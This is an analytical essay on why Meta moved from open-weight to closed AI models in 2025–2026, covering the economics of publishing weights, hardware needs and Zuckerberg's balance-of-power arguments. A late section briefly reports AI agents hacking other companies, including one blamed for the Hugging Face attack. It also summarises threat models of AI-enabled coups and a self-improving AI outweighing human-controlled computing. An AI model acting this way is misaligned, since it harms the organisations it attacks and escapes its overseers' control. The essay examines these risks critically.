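# Meta's turn from open AI models to closed "personal superintelligence": principle or strategy?

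## Open weights, Meta's models and the question of motive

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code. Until 2025 it let outsiders download its best models, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that this kept power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies. In the summer of 2025 he announced a new aim, "personal superintelligence", meaning a highly capable AI agent that serves each individual's own goals, and warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it gave away. Meta did not offer its next flagship model, launched in April 2026, for download. Since August 2026 it has again released some models for download, but not its strongest. These decisions do not establish whether Meta opposed concentrated power on principle or because that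 position suited its strategy for a while.

### What it means to hold the weights

A language model is a very long calculation. The computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the actual next token more probable, until the calculation produces fluent and often correct text. Nearly everything the finished model can do is stored in the weights, and the program that runs them is short by comparison.

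Once a leading model has been trained in a data centre, copying it takes only a large disk and a good connection. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, which take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Machines of that size can run it at a usable speed because only 42 billion of the weights are used to compute each token.

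With a closed model, the file never leaves the developer's control. Outsiders use the developer's products or pay to send requests through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's answer. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists the price of Muse Ember, a small closed model, as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The developer can raise the price, change the model or end the service.

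An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download. Unlike API customers, they can then run the model on their own machines, so that no request reaches the developer. They can also inspect its internals and change its behavior by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. In NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee gives the example of a hospital or government that wants to keep sensitive data under its own control and adapt a model to local languages and laws. He also cites a case from 2026, when attackers broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The company reportedly had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because the safeguards on closed models blocked the security work.

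Fine-tuning can also strip out an open model's safeguards, and nobody can pull the weights back once they are released. Sam Altman, the head of the rival developer OpenAI, made this point in 2025, according to Bhattacharjee. A developer can patch a closed model, watch how people use it and switch it off.

Published weights also help people who rent access to a model. Most people will never run Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights themselves, and CNA noted when the model came out that doing so at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise. But Meta named seven outside platforms that offered the model on the first day, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another and keep the same model. Offering a closed model on several platforms is different. Google Cloud began offering three newer Meta models in November 2026, but its customers get a managed API,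 according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud*.

Meta has usually called its downloadable models "open source", a software term that strictly means anyone may use, study, change and share the thing for any purpose. Open-weight models can fall short of this standard because of their licence or because material is missing. A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. That restriction does not meet the "any purpose" requirement. Muse Glimmer, a smaller model from August 2026, has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but users don't receive everything that went into making it, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*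 pointed out. Without the training data, people who have the weights can study what a model does far more easily than why it does it.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's language models fall into two families, Llama (2023 to 2025) and Muse (from 2026). In mid-2025 Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, to build its leading models.

| Date | Event | Weights available to download? |
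|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama, the first of the family | Yes |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1, with a letter from Zuckerberg in defence of open source | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes |
| Mid-2025 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | |
| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence | |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, the new flagship | No |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with a long essay from Zuckerberg | Yes |
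| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, the most capable models so far | No |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model | No |

Meta's openness peaked in July 2024, when Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, called the largest version of Llama 3.1 "the first frontier-level open source AI model", meaning that it was among the most capable models at the time. A year later, Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, reported a change of tone on the day Zuckerberg's new letter appeared. By July 2026 the press was treating the matter as settled. The Hindustan Times, in *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI*, expected Muse to replace Llama altogether and called this a pivot to proprietary models.

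That judgement lasted about a month. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that on 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that fits on one consumer graphics card. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the company also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Meta kept that promise a little over nine weeks later.

Size doesn't explain which models Meta opens, since it published an 816-billion-weight model in October and withheld its smallest one in November. The October models suggest that Meta's open models lag behind its best ones. Muse Spark Open came out three days after Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a stronger model, and by then the company was already using Muse Spark 1.3 as its point of comparison. The public therefore got a relative of a model that Meta had already surpassed twice. One case is thin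 evidence for a policy, though, and the release was still a large one.

Meta never closed everything. Its older research group, Fundamental AI Research, kept sharing scientific models throughout. At a meeting in the autumn of 2026, the group released a faster version of a model that simulates atoms and presented an open library of more than 45,000 computer-checked mathematical definitions and results, according to Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026). The turn to closed models concerns the general-purpose language models, which are also the ones Meta now sells. The next notable launch after Muse Ember was a $299 pocket device for Meta's AI agent, which went on sale on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *Meta starts selling $299 Muse Charm AI device*.

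### Three readings

In the Llama years, Meta could release its models openly with little loss of income, which closed developers could not. The models were expensive to train, but Meta made its money from advertising and didn't depend on charging for them. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research".

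By late 2026, Meta had a paid API and had been spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model*. Free copies of Muse Wonder would compete with the version Meta sells. The different accounts of Meta's motive all predicted the same behaviour while openness cost the company little, but their predictions now differ.

If Meta acted on principle, it believed that publishing weights was right and meant to keep doing it at a cost. The arrival of a price list should then have made little difference. Meta would keep publishing its best models, or something close to them, and would let others do business with them even where it lost sales. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reprints a 2024 passage in which Zuckerberg wrote that open source was safer as long as "everyone has access to similar generations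 of models". Giving away last year's model would not meet that condition.

The principle had an exception from early on. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024, as Nolan recalls, that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to open-source. Meta could therefore close a model and still be acting on principle, as long as danger is the real reason. In that case, it should be able to name the danger and show that the closed model poses it and the open ones don't. It should also release the weights of models that pass its safety tests, even when those models would sell well. Muse Ember is harder to explain this way, since danger isn't the obvious reason to keep a small model closed when it was built for routing requests and parsing long documents.

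On the business reading, Meta released open weights for commercial reasons. Bhattacharjee writes in NDTV that giving weights away costs Meta little and undercuts rivals who charge. If this reading is right, we would expect Meta to open models when it is behind or has nothing to sell, to close them when it has a product, and to use licences that stop competitors from reselling what it gives away. One premise of Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness fits this reading. He expected that, because AI development was so competitive, opening any given model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models", as Engadget quotes him. That reason no longer holds if a company's model pulls ahead.

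The business explanation is too flexible. It can attribute a closed model to Meta's desire for revenue and an open one to its desire for developers' goodwill or a favour from Washington, so it fits either choice after the fact without predicting it. To be worth testing, the explanation has to rule something out. Most naturally, it would imply that Meta never gives away a model on terms that plainly lose it more than they gain.

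There is a third possibility, which I will call the other-means reading.

On this account, Zuckerberg sincerely wants to spread power, and publishing weights was only one way to do it. His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, supports this. It rests safety on a "balance of power" and prosperity on individual empowerment, and a company could pursue both without publishing any weights. Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* reproduces his example of a courtroom, where someone who alone has a superintelligent lawyer wins even when wrong on the merits, but trials become fairer if everyone has one.

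The picture covers access but leaves out who employs the lawyers. If they all work for one firm, the firm can change their instructions or withdraw them. Publishing weights gives people control of a model as well as use of it, so a substitute would have to give them some control too. If the other-means reading is right, Meta should therefore give up power in other ways that involve some sacrifice as it closes its best models, such as privacy that shuts out Meta itself, good service for people who can't pay, and an outside body able to refuse a release. Zuckerberg has promised versions of some of these. He says that even Meta won't be able to read what users tell their agents, and that the company's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases. The early record on access is mixed, since Meta planned to offer Muse Wonder to subscribers first and later use it to develop specialised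 models for everyone.

How far should any of this move a reader? Bayes' rule gives a rough guide. For the principle reading P, the business reading B and some piece of conduct E,

$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid E)}{\Pr(B \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid P)}{\Pr(E \mid B)} \times \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(B)}$$

Meta's conduct is evidence of its motive only to the extent that it was more likely under one reading, principle or business, than under the other. Publishing Llama was likely under both, so the Llama years provide almost no evidence either way, though they look like the best evidence of principle. The closing of Muse Wonder is stronger evidence. To use invented numbers, if it was 90% likely under the business reading and 30% likely under the principle reading (the chance of a genuine safety exception), someone who began at even odds should end at three to one for business. But someone who thinks the safety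 exception was always broad might replace the 30% with 80%, and the closing would then barely change their view. Much of the disagreement about Meta probably comes from different estimates of that number.

Even a good test of this kind can't prove Meta's motive. The new division, the letter and what Meta calls a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work all came within a few months of each other in the summer of 2025, and Llama had already been trailing its rivals. New leadership, higher costs, a wish to catch up and real worry about danger could each have led Meta to keep Muse Spark closed, and we can't observe what would have happened if only one of them had changed. Meta's chief executive, researchers and lawyers can also back the same release for different reasons. And people often believe what is in their interest to believe, so while openness required little sacrifice, Zuckerberg himself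 may not have known whether he would keep to it once it required more.

Motive is a separate matter from whether the argument is right. Fight for the Future (2026), an advocacy group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called the August essay self-serving and full of ridiculous claims. But it agreed with Zuckerberg that open source AI is vital for keeping oligarchs from controlling everything.

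## Does open release keep power from concentrating?

Zuckerberg argued for spreading control of AI models in the letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. His August 2026 essay is mostly about spreading their use. He presents both approaches as answers to concentrated power, but they rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the other.

### The 2024 argument

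Zuckerberg didn't write the 2024 letter as a deduction, but its case runs roughly like this:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, change the copies or cut anyone off.
2. Many companies, universities, governments and individuals can run those weights and adapt them.
3. So the developer doesn't control who uses the model or what for.
4. Power over AI comes mainly from controlling access to capable models.
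5. So publishing the weights of the best models keeps that power from ending up with a few companies.

The claim that nobody can recall published weights is hard to dispute, but this protects people only for the model they already have. A developer can stop publishing at any time, leaving its users with an aging model while closed models improve. How much that matters depends on how fast the field moves. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which is a problem for his earlier case for open release. If he's right, whoever is ahead keeps much of the power even when open weights trail the best closed model by only a few months.

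Other developers can still supply open models, though. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes the Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Someone who loses access to Meta's next model could switch to one of those. The 2024 argument therefore depends on some developer continuing to publish strong weights, but it matters little whether that developer is Meta.

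### Who can run 816 billion weights?

Whether many people can run a model depends on its size. A model with $N$ weights, stored at $b$ bits each, takes up

$$M = N \times \frac{b}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

For Muse Spark Open, $N$ is 816 billion. The machines in the last column are the largest Mac Studios. Meta has run the model on Mac Studios, which are Apple desktop computers.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 512 GB machines needed |
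|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | 4 |
| 8 | 816 GB | 2 |
| 4 | 408 GB | 1 |

Quantization, or rounding the weights to fewer bits, shrinks the model but makes it somewhat less accurate. All 816 billion weights must be in memory even though each token uses only 42 billion, because the next token may use a different 42 billion.

The 4-bit row is optimistic. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* gives file sizes for Meta's much smaller open model. At 16 bits Glimmer takes up 59.55 GB, which is about what 30 billion weights should. One 4-bit version takes 15.88 GB, close to the expected 15, but another takes 25.42 GB because it leaves parts of the model unrounded. If Muse Spark Open overshot by the same proportions, its 4-bit versions would need about 430 GB and 690 GB, and the larger one would no longer fit on a single machine. (A bigger model may do better,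 since the unrounded parts are often a smaller share of it.)

A machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. Classmethod set aside three times as much memory for this as for Glimmer's weights, which was enough for about 73 simultaneous sessions of 64,000 tokens each. So one desktop machine has enough memory to run Glimmer for a small office.

Four linked Mac Studios ran Muse Spark Open at more than 36 tokens a second in Apple's tests, according to *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026) on Letem světem Applem, a Czech site about Apple products. Running nonstop, they would produce about 3.1 million tokens a day. That's plenty for one person's agent, and a law firm or a university department could afford the machines. Most households couldn't, so they would have to use a host. The licence's $20 million revenue limit gives Meta a say over hosting too, since a firm able to serve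 millions of people will usually exceed it. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit, according to Financial Express.

Many people can therefore run Glimmer. Muse Spark Open can be run by many organisations, and everyone else can choose among the hosts Meta's licence allows.

### What open weights leave concentrated

Even if everyone could run the weights, power over AI wouldn't necessarily spread, because most of it may not come from access to models. In their Nature paper *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) looked at what goes into an AI system besides the model, including data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They concluded that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in the industry. Outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but to train a competing one they would need resources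 that a few large companies hold.

Distribution shows the same pattern. Letem světem Applem lists four places to get Muse Spark Open's weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run three of them.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that open weights are beneficial because they widen access, let people adapt a model and run it locally, and spread decisions about acceptable behaviour beyond the developer. It also notes that the developer can't withdraw the model and can barely monitor what people do with it, both of which can help or harm.

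These papers are compatible, since they are largely about different kinds of power. A hospital that holds a model's weights is protected if the developer raises prices or changes its policy, but it is no closer to training a rival model and may still rent its computers from one of the same few companies. The 2024 argument therefore holds for the power a developer has over people who depend on its model, but publishing weights does little to increase the number of companies that can build such models.

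### The 2026 argument

Zuckerberg put the newer version in a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July 2026, two weeks before the long essay. As Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes it, the defining question was "who will have access" to superintelligence. The essay's reasoning, put in order, is:

1. People's values conflict, so no single AI could be good to everyone, however well its makers built it.
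2. People are safe from one another, and from companies and governments, when competing interests have enough power to check each other.
3. Superintelligence in a few hands would destroy that balance.
4. If everyone has an agent that pursues their own goals, the balance holds.
5. So the safest course is to deliver superintelligence to everyone.

Zuckerberg supports this with the courtroom example, where he expects justice to be fairer than it is today if everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. He makes similar arguments about cybersecurity and business. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix security holes. If only one business had superintelligence, it would crush its competitors, whereas universal access would make the economy livelier.

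Each example compares a world where one party has the technology with a world where everyone has it. None covers the case where everyone has some and a few have far more, which is the most likely result of any plan with free and paid tiers, including Zuckerberg's.

The idea that competing interests check each other also has a gap. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that democratic checks are designed, and depend on constitutions, due process and institutions able to enforce them. Without those, competition can just as easily produce collusion or an arms race. The best reply is that Zuckerberg doesn't propose to do without courts and elections, and that citizens with capable agents could use both better. But then checking power still depends largely on those institutions, and handing out agents doesn't create strong ones where they are weak.

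The bigger change from 2024 is that none of these five steps requires anyone to publish weights. An agent running in Meta's data centre would satisfy them. Zuckerberg still calls open source an important force against centralization, but in 2026 he promises only to release "some open source models". The balance-of-power idea was already in the 2024 letter, which argued that with wide deployment, large actors with more computing power could hold smaller bad actors in check. The letter used that idea to support publishing weights, but it is now the main argument, with publishing weights in support.

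This makes Zuckerberg's trustworthiness matter more. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) accepts the case against centralization but calls him the last person to trust with it, because Facebook helped turn an open web into a closed silo and went to court against people who built on top of it. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, also agrees with the basic proposition but doesn't trust Zuckerberg to carry it out. Such distrust is mostly irrelevant to the 2024 argument, since a hospital with the weights on its own disks doesn't need the publisher's continued goodwill, but it is a serious objection to the 2026 argument, because the company keeps running the agent for as long as anyone uses it.

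### Using a model and controlling it

The provider of a closed model keeps several powers over its users. The private mode Meta has promised for its agents would remove one of them, the power to read what users write.

| | Closed agent run by Meta | The same agent in private mode | Open weights on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price? | Meta | Meta | Nobody, but the user pays for hardware and electricity |
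| Who can withdraw or replace the model? | Meta | Meta | The user |
| Who can read the requests? | Meta | Only the user, if the promise holds | Only the user |
| Who sets the default behaviour? | Meta | Meta | Meta at first, but the user can retrain the model |

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI, shares the essay's stated goal but puts this objection most sharply. He calls the plan "home ownership in a company town", saying that balancing power among a system's users doesn't balance power over the system itself. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes him in an AI-assisted round-up of responses to the essay.

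Privacy does matter for power, because a company that can read what billions of people tell their agents about their health, money and plans would know more about them than any government does. Private mode would prevent that, but it is harder to build than the comparison with WhatsApp suggests. A messaging server can pass on encrypted text without reading it, whereas a model has to work on readable text. That text must be either on the user's device, which limits the size of the model, or inside protected hardware in a data centre, which users can't inspect for themselves. Serious Insights therefore asks for independent audits and clear rules on what metadata stays visible and how long the provider keeps any data. It also wants the protection to be on by default where possible, since an optional setting mostly protects the people who find it.

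A really private mode would also make misuse harder to detect, as open weights do. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help police identify people who abuse their systems, but a company that can't see users' requests has much less evidence to offer.

Private mode most obviously leaves Meta with power over how its agents behave by default. Zuckerberg says Meta will align each agent with its user's goals instead of the company's, within "legal and safety boundaries". But somebody still has to set those boundaries and pay for the free version. His essay uses "balance of power" 23 times and never mentions "advertising", according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. If ads do fund the agents, advertisers could pay to have an assistant steer its user towards what they sell, an objection raised in Tech Policy Press' *When an AI manifesto runs into reality*.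 An agent could do this without anyone at Meta reading the conversation.

Zuckerberg's best reply is that people will abandon an agent that works against them. That is a fair point about crude manipulation, but it is weaker when the steering is too slight to notice or when leaving is hard. Someone whose agent has built up several years of information about their finances, family and habits loses all of it by switching, unless they can take it along. Serious Insights calls for portable context and memory, agents that work with one another, and open standards. Unlike private mode alone, these measures would bring access to a service closer to control, even without published weights.

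### Auctioning the superintelligence

Everyone is supposed to get a free version. People who want more computing power would bid for it in what Zuckerberg calls "a dynamic auction mechanism". He says this will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

Auctions are good at putting scarce capacity where buyers will pay most for it, but willingness to pay depends on how much money a buyer has. A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose each person $i$ has wealth $m_i$ and bids the same fraction $s$ of it, and total capacity is $C$. The price $p$ settles where total spending buys all the capacity, so $pC = s\sum_j m_j$, and each person gets

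$$c_i = \frac{s\,m_i}{p} = C\,\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Shares of computing power then equal shares of wealth. According to Tech Policy Press, the richest 1% of households own as much as the bottom 90%, so in this model each household in the top 1% would get, on average, 90 times as much computing power as one in the bottom 90%. But people don't all bid the same fraction of their wealth. Rich households might spend a smaller fraction on a personal assistant, while companies in a lawsuit or a price war might spend a larger one. Serious Insights gives the example of an advertising firm outbidding a rare-disease researcher.

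Zuckerberg thinks extra computing power matters even when everyone has the same model. He says police and armies will stay ahead of criminals because they will own more computing power and can therefore get much more intelligence out of a model that both sides have. By the same reasoning, a litigant who buys more computing power gets a better lawyer out of the same model, so Zuckerberg is inconsistent when he ignores this effect in his description of the courtroom.

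The courtroom example works better as a comparison with today. Many people now go to court without a lawyer, and a free, very good AI agent could help them a great deal even if the other side has a stronger one. How much the gap between the two agents matters depends on the kind of case. If most cases depend on finding the right rule and filing the right papers, a free agent may get a person nearly all the way, and the gap matters little. It matters far more if the better arguer usually wins. Serious Insights leans towards this pessimistic answer, and adds that machine-written claims could flood the courts and favour whoever can pay people to check them. Some branches of law probably fit each description. It is reasonable to hope for something fairer than today, but the auction doesn't fit a claim of equal empowerment.

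### Attack and defence

The cybersecurity example has a different weakness, because attackers and defenders don't face the same task. An attacker needs one way in, as Serious Insights points out, while the defender has to guard them all. If an organisation has $n$ entry points, each with an independent chance $p$ of containing a usable hole, the chance of at least one hole is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system has 1,000 entry points and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting through each one, the chance of at least one breach is 63%. If AI tools help defenders cut the chance for each entry point to 0.01%, the total falls to under 10%. So defenders need not lose, even though an attacker needs only one way in, but they have to be extremely thorough. Organisations that are slow to install fixes stay exposed while everyone else gets safer.

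Zuckerberg hopes that superintelligence will eventually make most code provably secure, which would bring $p$ close to zero. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of their models during training, along with engineers to fix critical systems before release. He allows for "some period of advantage" for the government. This is a sensible way to deal with the asymmetry, but in proposing it he admits that defenders need better access than everyone else for a while, which isn't what the thought experiment describes.

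He also points to the Hugging Face attack, where the victim relied on an open model for its defence. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the attack to an internal agent at OpenAI, a closed laboratory. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from weights they can run without permission, but it is little evidence of what attackers will do with open weights of equal strength. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future makes a similar case for openness in Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, saying that shared open systems matter for protecting voting systems and benefits infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking. He adds that if everyone used Meta's designs, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit, so he wants support for open AI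 beyond the big companies.

The argument is harder to make for biology, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software. Zuckerberg replies that harmful synthesis has been possible for decades and has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because there's less money in it than in cyberattacks. He wants controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

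Platformer objects that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, leave no chance to learn from the first failure and adjust. Open weights make this problem worse because the developer can't adjust a model it has already released. The two versions of the argument conflict most here, because a company that can shut off a dangerous user can also shut off anyone else.

How much danger an open model adds also depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues called this added danger marginal risk, and found in 2024 that existing research was too thin to estimate it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They studied much weaker models, so their finding is no reassurance about the models of 2026, but marginal risk is still the right thing to ask about. If an equally capable open model is already on the internet, another release adds little danger, but it also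 does little to spread power.

### Agents that don't serve their owners

The argument so far assumes that agents do what their owners want, but giving a system to more people doesn't make it easier to control. Platformer's main complaint is that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a matter of who has AI, when we don't yet know how to control it reliably. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes the same complaint in Chan and Ortutay. He notes that AI models, including Meta's own, have recently hacked other companies, and asks why anyone expects to control something far more capable.

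Zuckerberg argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people adopt and scrutinise personal agents, the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its user intends) must have been solved. Mass use would expose common failures, but people often adopt products with rare or hidden faults, and billions of users could be satisfied with an agent that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances. Copies of one model also share its faults, so they are a poor check on each other. Zuckerberg partly recognises this when he says that having several laboratories, with models that have different values, would make the balance stronger.

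*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the related danger of people using AI to seize power. Taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle: leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Publishing the weights of a leading model directly counters exclusive access. It may also help outsiders look for secret loyalties, though reading a model's intentions from its weights is still very difficult. It does not stop a government from replacing its soldiers with loyal AI systems. Giving everyone an agent from the same provider could make secret loyalties more dangerous,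 because corrupting that provider's model would corrupt everyone's agent.

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his theory. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else while running on a small part of the world's computers. His remedy is to devote the "significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals. His numbers show that a majority may not be nearly enough. If the self-improving system has a share $x$ of all computing power and uses it $k$ times as efficiently, it outweighs the rest when

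$$kx > 1-x, \quad \text{or} \quad x > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With $k = 100$, a share of just under 1% of the world's computing power is enough, so people could control 99% of it and still lose the balance of power.

The remedy can work only if the improvements soon reach everyone else's agents too, which brings $k$ back towards 1. Publishing the improved weights would do that for anyone with the hardware. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But a laboratory that sold access to its improved model wouldn't be keeping it for itself in his sense, and it would still decide how much of it everyone else could use.

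## When giving a model away pays: economic reasoning and other companies' choices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can sell the model too. How much this costs the developer depends on what else it sells, and the business reading of Meta's conduct rests on that point. The reasoning is older than language models and applies to many other companies, so their choices offer a rough test of it.

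### Cheap complements

Two products are complements if people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) that software companies should therefore try to turn their products' complements into commodities, meaning goods that many competitors sell in nearly identical form.

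One of his examples is the personal computer. When Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM, it kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. Competition among them lowered prices, so more people bought computers, and every computer needed an operating system. Suppose, with invented prices, that a customer will pay up to $1,000 for a computer and its operating system. If competition lowers the computer's price from $900 to $600, the most Microsoft can charge rises from $100 to $400.

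Spolsky used the same logic to explain why big companies paid for open-source software. IBM was becoming a consulting firm, and consulting is a complement of business software. Netscape gave away its web browser to make money on server software.

The complements are less obvious for a company that relies on advertising. Meta needs people to spend time in its apps and businesses to place ads there. Cheap AI helps with both, because creators can make more pictures and videos for the feed, and a shop without an agency can produce its own campaign. Meta gains when AI gets cheaper everywhere, no matter who built the models and even if it earns nothing from AI directly.

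The complement argument fits Meta less well than it fits computers and operating systems, though, because nobody has to buy a Meta ad to use a language model. Cheaper video also fills the feeds of YouTube and TikTok, so Meta would bear the whole cost of training the model but share the benefit with its rivals. Meta could also get much of the gain by offering a closed model for free in its own apps. The argument therefore better explains why Meta would want cheap AI than why it would publish weights.

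### Zuckerberg's business reasons

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter gave reasons that come closer to explaining why Meta published its models. One was his experience with Apple, which charges developers and decides what their iPhone apps may do. Zuckerberg wrote that this had held Meta's services back, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's AI model in the same way.

That is a strong reason to build a model but a weaker reason to publish it, since a closed model of its own would also free Meta from outside suppliers. Zuckerberg connected the two by arguing that if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would build tools, chips and services around it, so Llama would fall behind and Meta might end up needing a competitor's model. Spolsky describes a similar defensive move in the browser market. Microsoft's browser was already free, so Netscape couldn't undercut it, but he suggests that an open-source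 alternative was still worth funding because it kept Microsoft from a complete monopoly, which it could have used to make browsing more expensive in other ways.

Zuckerberg also expected outsiders to improve what Meta released. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) looks for signs of this by comparing weekly activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, between about 6,400 language-model researchers and about 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. It excludes Meta employees. After the first Llama came out in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

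Habibi doesn't make strong causal claims from this. The researchers' activity was already growing somewhat faster before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks afterward. The figures also count everything these people did on GitHub, most of which Meta may never have used. They are decent evidence that Llama increased activity in the field, but they don't measure how much Meta gained from it.

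The third reason, that Meta had no revenue to lose from selling access to its models, was true in 2024, but Zuckerberg hadn't ruled out selling. Habibi quotes him saying in 2023 that he didn't expect Llama to bring in much revenue soon, "but over the long term, hopefully that can be something". The remark shows that Meta was already thinking about revenue from its Llama models in the year it first released them. That doesn't mean it planned to close Llama, because a company can also earn money from an open model through hosting or licences.

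### The condition for publishing

If a company cares only about profit, it should publish a model when

$$I + S + R > L + H$$

Here $I$ is the value of outside improvements, $S$ is the value of reducing the risk of depending on a supplier, and $R$ is the gain from pushing down rivals' prices. The losses are $L$, the revenue the company loses from access sales minus the cost of running the model for those customers, and $H$, the harm from helping competitors. All five are in dollars over the model's useful life.

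The following numbers are assumptions that only illustrate the condition. Both companies have equally good models and get the same benefits from publishing them. One sells no access to its model. The other sells $2 billion of access, half of it profit, and would lose 60% of that profit if customers could run the model themselves or rent it from cheaper hosts. In the last column, the second company publishes an older model instead, so it gets only 60% of the benefits but loses just 20% of its profit from access and helps competitors less.

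| Assumed values, $ million | Sells no access | Sells access | Sells access, publishes an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside improvements, $I$ | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| Lower supplier risk, $S$ | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Pressure on rivals' prices, $R$ | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Lost access revenue, $L$ | 0 | 600 | 200 |
| Help to competitors, $H$ | 250 | 250 | 100 |
| **Net gain from publishing** | **+350** | **−250** | **+60** |

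The company that sells no access should publish its model, while the one that sells access should keep its best model closed but can still gain by publishing an older one. Meta's pairing of Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open in October 2026 resembles the second approach. The revenue limit in Muse Spark Open's licence lowers $L$ further, because Meta could charge large hosts.

The table probably overstates how much the second company gains from lowering rivals' prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that open weights lower the prices of closed models because customers who could credibly switch can bargain harder, even if none ever does. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. But a seller that publishes a strong model also gives its own customers this bargaining power. So when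 Meta began charging for access, it had revenue to lose and less to gain from a price war.

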